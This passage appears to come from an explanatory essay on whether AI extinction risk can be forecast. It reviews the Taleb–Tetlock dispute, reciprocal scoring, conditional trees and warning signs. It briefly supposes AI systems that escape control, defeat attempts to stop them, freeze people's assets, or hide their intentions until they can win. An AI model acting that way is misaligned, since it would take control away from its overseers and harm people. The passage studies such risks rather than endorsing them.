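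If extinction estimates are unreliable, that is a problem for low estimates as well as high ones, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know this. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

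They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they need to examine only the possible reasons for overestimating the risk. That is a respectable view about how governments should justify coercion, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also find it hard to avoid using numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15 percent chance of doom optimistic, they commented that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would describe that way, which puts their own threshold for optimism at around 0.015 percent.

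### Taleb and Tetlock

A similar dispute had already taken place over pandemics. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) called superforecasting a "masquerade" and argued that "sports-like" tournaments are the wrong tool for studying extremes, and that researchers should use extreme value theory instead.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied to Taleb in 2022 that the US intelligence community had wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and that estimating extremes had never been the goal. They compared his complaint to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30 percent because people still can't see predators miles away.

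They also described how better forecasting helps someone deciding when to raise an alarm. In their illustration, based on rough figures for accuracy, a superforecaster who wants to catch half of all real threats raises a false alarm in 16 percent of harmless cases, compared with 31 percent for an ordinary forecaster. To catch 99 percent of threats, the superforecaster must accept false alarms in 90 percent of harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster in 96 percent. The advantage mostly disappears when missing any threat is unacceptable, as many would say it is with extinction.

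Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that the chance of passing a threshold says little about the expected harm. Let *P*ₓ be the chance that losses exceed *x*. The contribution to expected loss from outcomes above a threshold *K* is

*K* × *P*ₖ + ∫ *P*ₓ d*x*, from *x* = *K* upward

A tournament question about whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people addresses only the first term. If *P*ₓ falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), the second term is 1/(α − 1) times the first, so it is half as large when α is 3 but four times as large when α is 1.25. For pandemics and wars, Taleb and colleagues put α below 1, where the formula gives an infinite sum, although real deaths can't exceed the world's population.

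This is a strong objection to judging pandemic risk by the probability of a million deaths. It applies much less to extinction, because no death toll can be larger. If we count only people alive at the time, the second term is zero, and the expected loss depends entirely on the probability of extinction, which forecasters find hard to estimate.

Taleb's other argument bears more directly on AI. The 2020 paper argued that greater uncertainty makes the case for precaution more obvious, because a passenger who is unsure of the pilot's skill should get off the plane. On this view, the unreliability of AI forecasts would itself be a reason to slow down. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers objected that almost any technology has a worst-case story, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Deciding which stories are too improbable to act on requires at least a rough probability, even if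 nobody writes it down.

Taleb and colleagues restrict precaution to risks that multiply and spread through a whole system, as epidemics do. That narrows the list but sets no threshold for how plausible a story about such a risk must be. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers are right that a decision needs some judgment of probability, but that doesn't mean tournament winners are good at making one. They concede that nobody knows how rare an event must be before superforecasters lose their advantage.

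### Does a record support high estimates any better?

Critics of the superforecasters' low figures say that many superforecasters knew too little about AI and treated the absence of past disasters as reassurance. Defenders reply that the experts chose their field partly because they were worried. Both complaints are plausible, and recruitment for the 2022 tournament may have distorted each group's figures. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting. The most worried experts may have declined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. The tournament medians could therefore overstate the estimates of superforecasters in general and understate those of experts. Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' figures.

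The superforecasters also disagreed with one another, which makes their record harder to rely on. A quarter of them gave 1 percent or more for AI extinction by 2100, and another quarter gave figures close to zero. They had all shown skill on ordinary questions and had months to exchange arguments. If that skill carried over fully, their answers would probably be much closer together. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, also published much higher estimates of AI catastrophe in 2022, so forecasters with good everyday records can reach very different answers.

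A good everyday record doesn't support an extinction estimate of 20 percent any better than it supports one of 0.1 percent. Tournaments have tested many forecasts of 20 percent, but on questions about elections and bond yields. A forecaster's record on those questions would be equally likely if they were calibrated everywhere or if the AI disasters they rate at 20 percent happened 0.1 percent of the time.

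AI experts' better forecasts of AI progress are evidence for their views on when powerful AI will arrive, which is one part of an extinction estimate, but not for their views on whether such AI would kill everyone. In the 2023 study, the skeptics and the worried group gave nearly the same probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100, but their extinction estimates differed more than a hundredfold.

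High estimates are easier to test in one respect, especially if they have a near deadline. For example, the OpenAI researcher's reported estimate was 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If three years passed safely under those conditions, the result would favor an estimate near zero over the 70 percent estimate by a factor of more than three. For an estimate of 20 percent by 2100, even survival to the end of the century would shift the odds by a factor of about 1.25.

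Karger advises running any calculation with both groups' numbers. If the decision is the same at 0.3 percent and at 3 percent, nobody needs to settle which group is more trustworthy. Sometimes, though, the choice of forecasts matters. Rodriguez mentioned a study by the economist Matt Clancy on whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, and its results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used.

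### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Since nobody can wait for the outcome, researchers have looked for other ways to reward careful forecasts. One is reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its distant questions. Organizers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast, so they can score everybody within days.

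The *Reciprocal Scoring* paper illustrates the incentive with three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, so they could settle on any of these numbers, including the two that take little or no work. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three forecasters always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, only 500 million can win.

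In an experiment on questions with known answers, researchers randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or a control group that was not held accountable for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, two panels of skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the panels largely agreed on how the policies ranked.

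The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as ordinary scoring does, but not that hard work leads to the truth on every subject. If both groups believe that the risk is 0.1 percent when the evidence supports 2 percent, they will predict each other's estimates perfectly and collect the full reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth", since the teams may share misconceptions.

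The forecasters also remained far apart on AI extinction after months of serious work, which casts doubt on the assumption that such work leads everyone to the same answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could simply start from the published medians. The 2021 paper suggests basing prizes on the squared distance from the other group's median, which, like the Brier score, barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Measuring the distance in log odds would at least give the groups a reason to take the difference between 1 and 0.1 percent seriously.

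### Conditional trees

Another approach is to identify earlier events that would change people's minds. A conditional tree starts with a question that will resolve within a few years, such as whether AI will pass a demanding programming test by 2030. Each answer forms a branch, and forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe on each one. Starting with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would be useless, because neither answer should affect anyone's view of AI.

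McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their ideas into 75 questions about AI. Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, then said how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of AI extinction by 2100. The researchers combined the two answers into a value of information, which is high only if an event is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot.

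Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But the best question overall, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, reached only 6.34 percent of the maximum possible value. The second best, at 3.55 percent, covered events such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year.

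The skeptics in the 2023 study show why the values are so low. They said their estimate of about 0.1 percent would rise to 1 percent if independent testers found by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself. They gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only from 0.1 percent to about 0.09 percent if the testers don't find such abilities by then.

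When the questions resolve, researchers can check how accurate the forecasts of the early events were and whether people changed their minds as they said they would. A skeptic who said they would move from 0.1 to 1 percent if the testers said "yes", and then doesn't, will have been wrong about their own reasoning. But the outcomes can't show whether 1 percent was the right estimate, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction.

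### Steps and warning signs

An analyst can also divide the risk into a chain of steps. In one possible chain, powerful AI must arrive by some date, pursue harmful goals, escape control, defeat every attempt to stop it and then kill everyone. If each step has a 25 percent chance given the ones before it, the total is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. The analyst then estimates five probabilities of a size that forecasters have practice with, instead of one tiny probability.

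But small errors in the steps compound. If each chance is actually 35 percent, the combined chance is 0.5 percent, more than five times as high. An error of ten points at each step would be hard to notice in an ordinary forecasting record. The chain also covers only one route to extinction, and analysts may leave out others, as the mechanics left out causes of starting failures. People can check the first step, because they will find out when powerful AI arrives. The later steps are about a world nobody has yet observed, and if the answer to the last one is "yes", nobody will be left to score it.

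Warning signs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a serious accident, in which an AI system evades control for several weeks, would occur by 2035 in half of the possible futures that end in extinction and in 5 percent of the others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent should raise it to about 1 percent if the accident happens and lower it to 0.05 percent if it doesn't. Everyone will be able to see whether the accident happened, but nobody will be able to check the figure of one half, because that would take a record of how often such accidents precede extinctions.

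Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that early-warning questions help only if the events are precursors. They also describe a trade-off between how likely an event is and how much it would change the risk, with the best questions somewhere in the middle. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that forecasters would learn almost nothing from asking about it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would hardly change the risk.

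A long series of AI accidents of different sizes would be more useful than any single warning sign, because researchers could test a risk model on the smaller accidents, as Ord and colleagues suggest for catastrophes in general. But an AI system that hid its intentions until it could win might not cause any smaller accidents first.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on milestones is evidence that someone will forecast later milestones well. Within a few years, such tournaments could show who best understands the speed of AI progress. But the 2026 review describes extending these methods to distant questions as an open problem.
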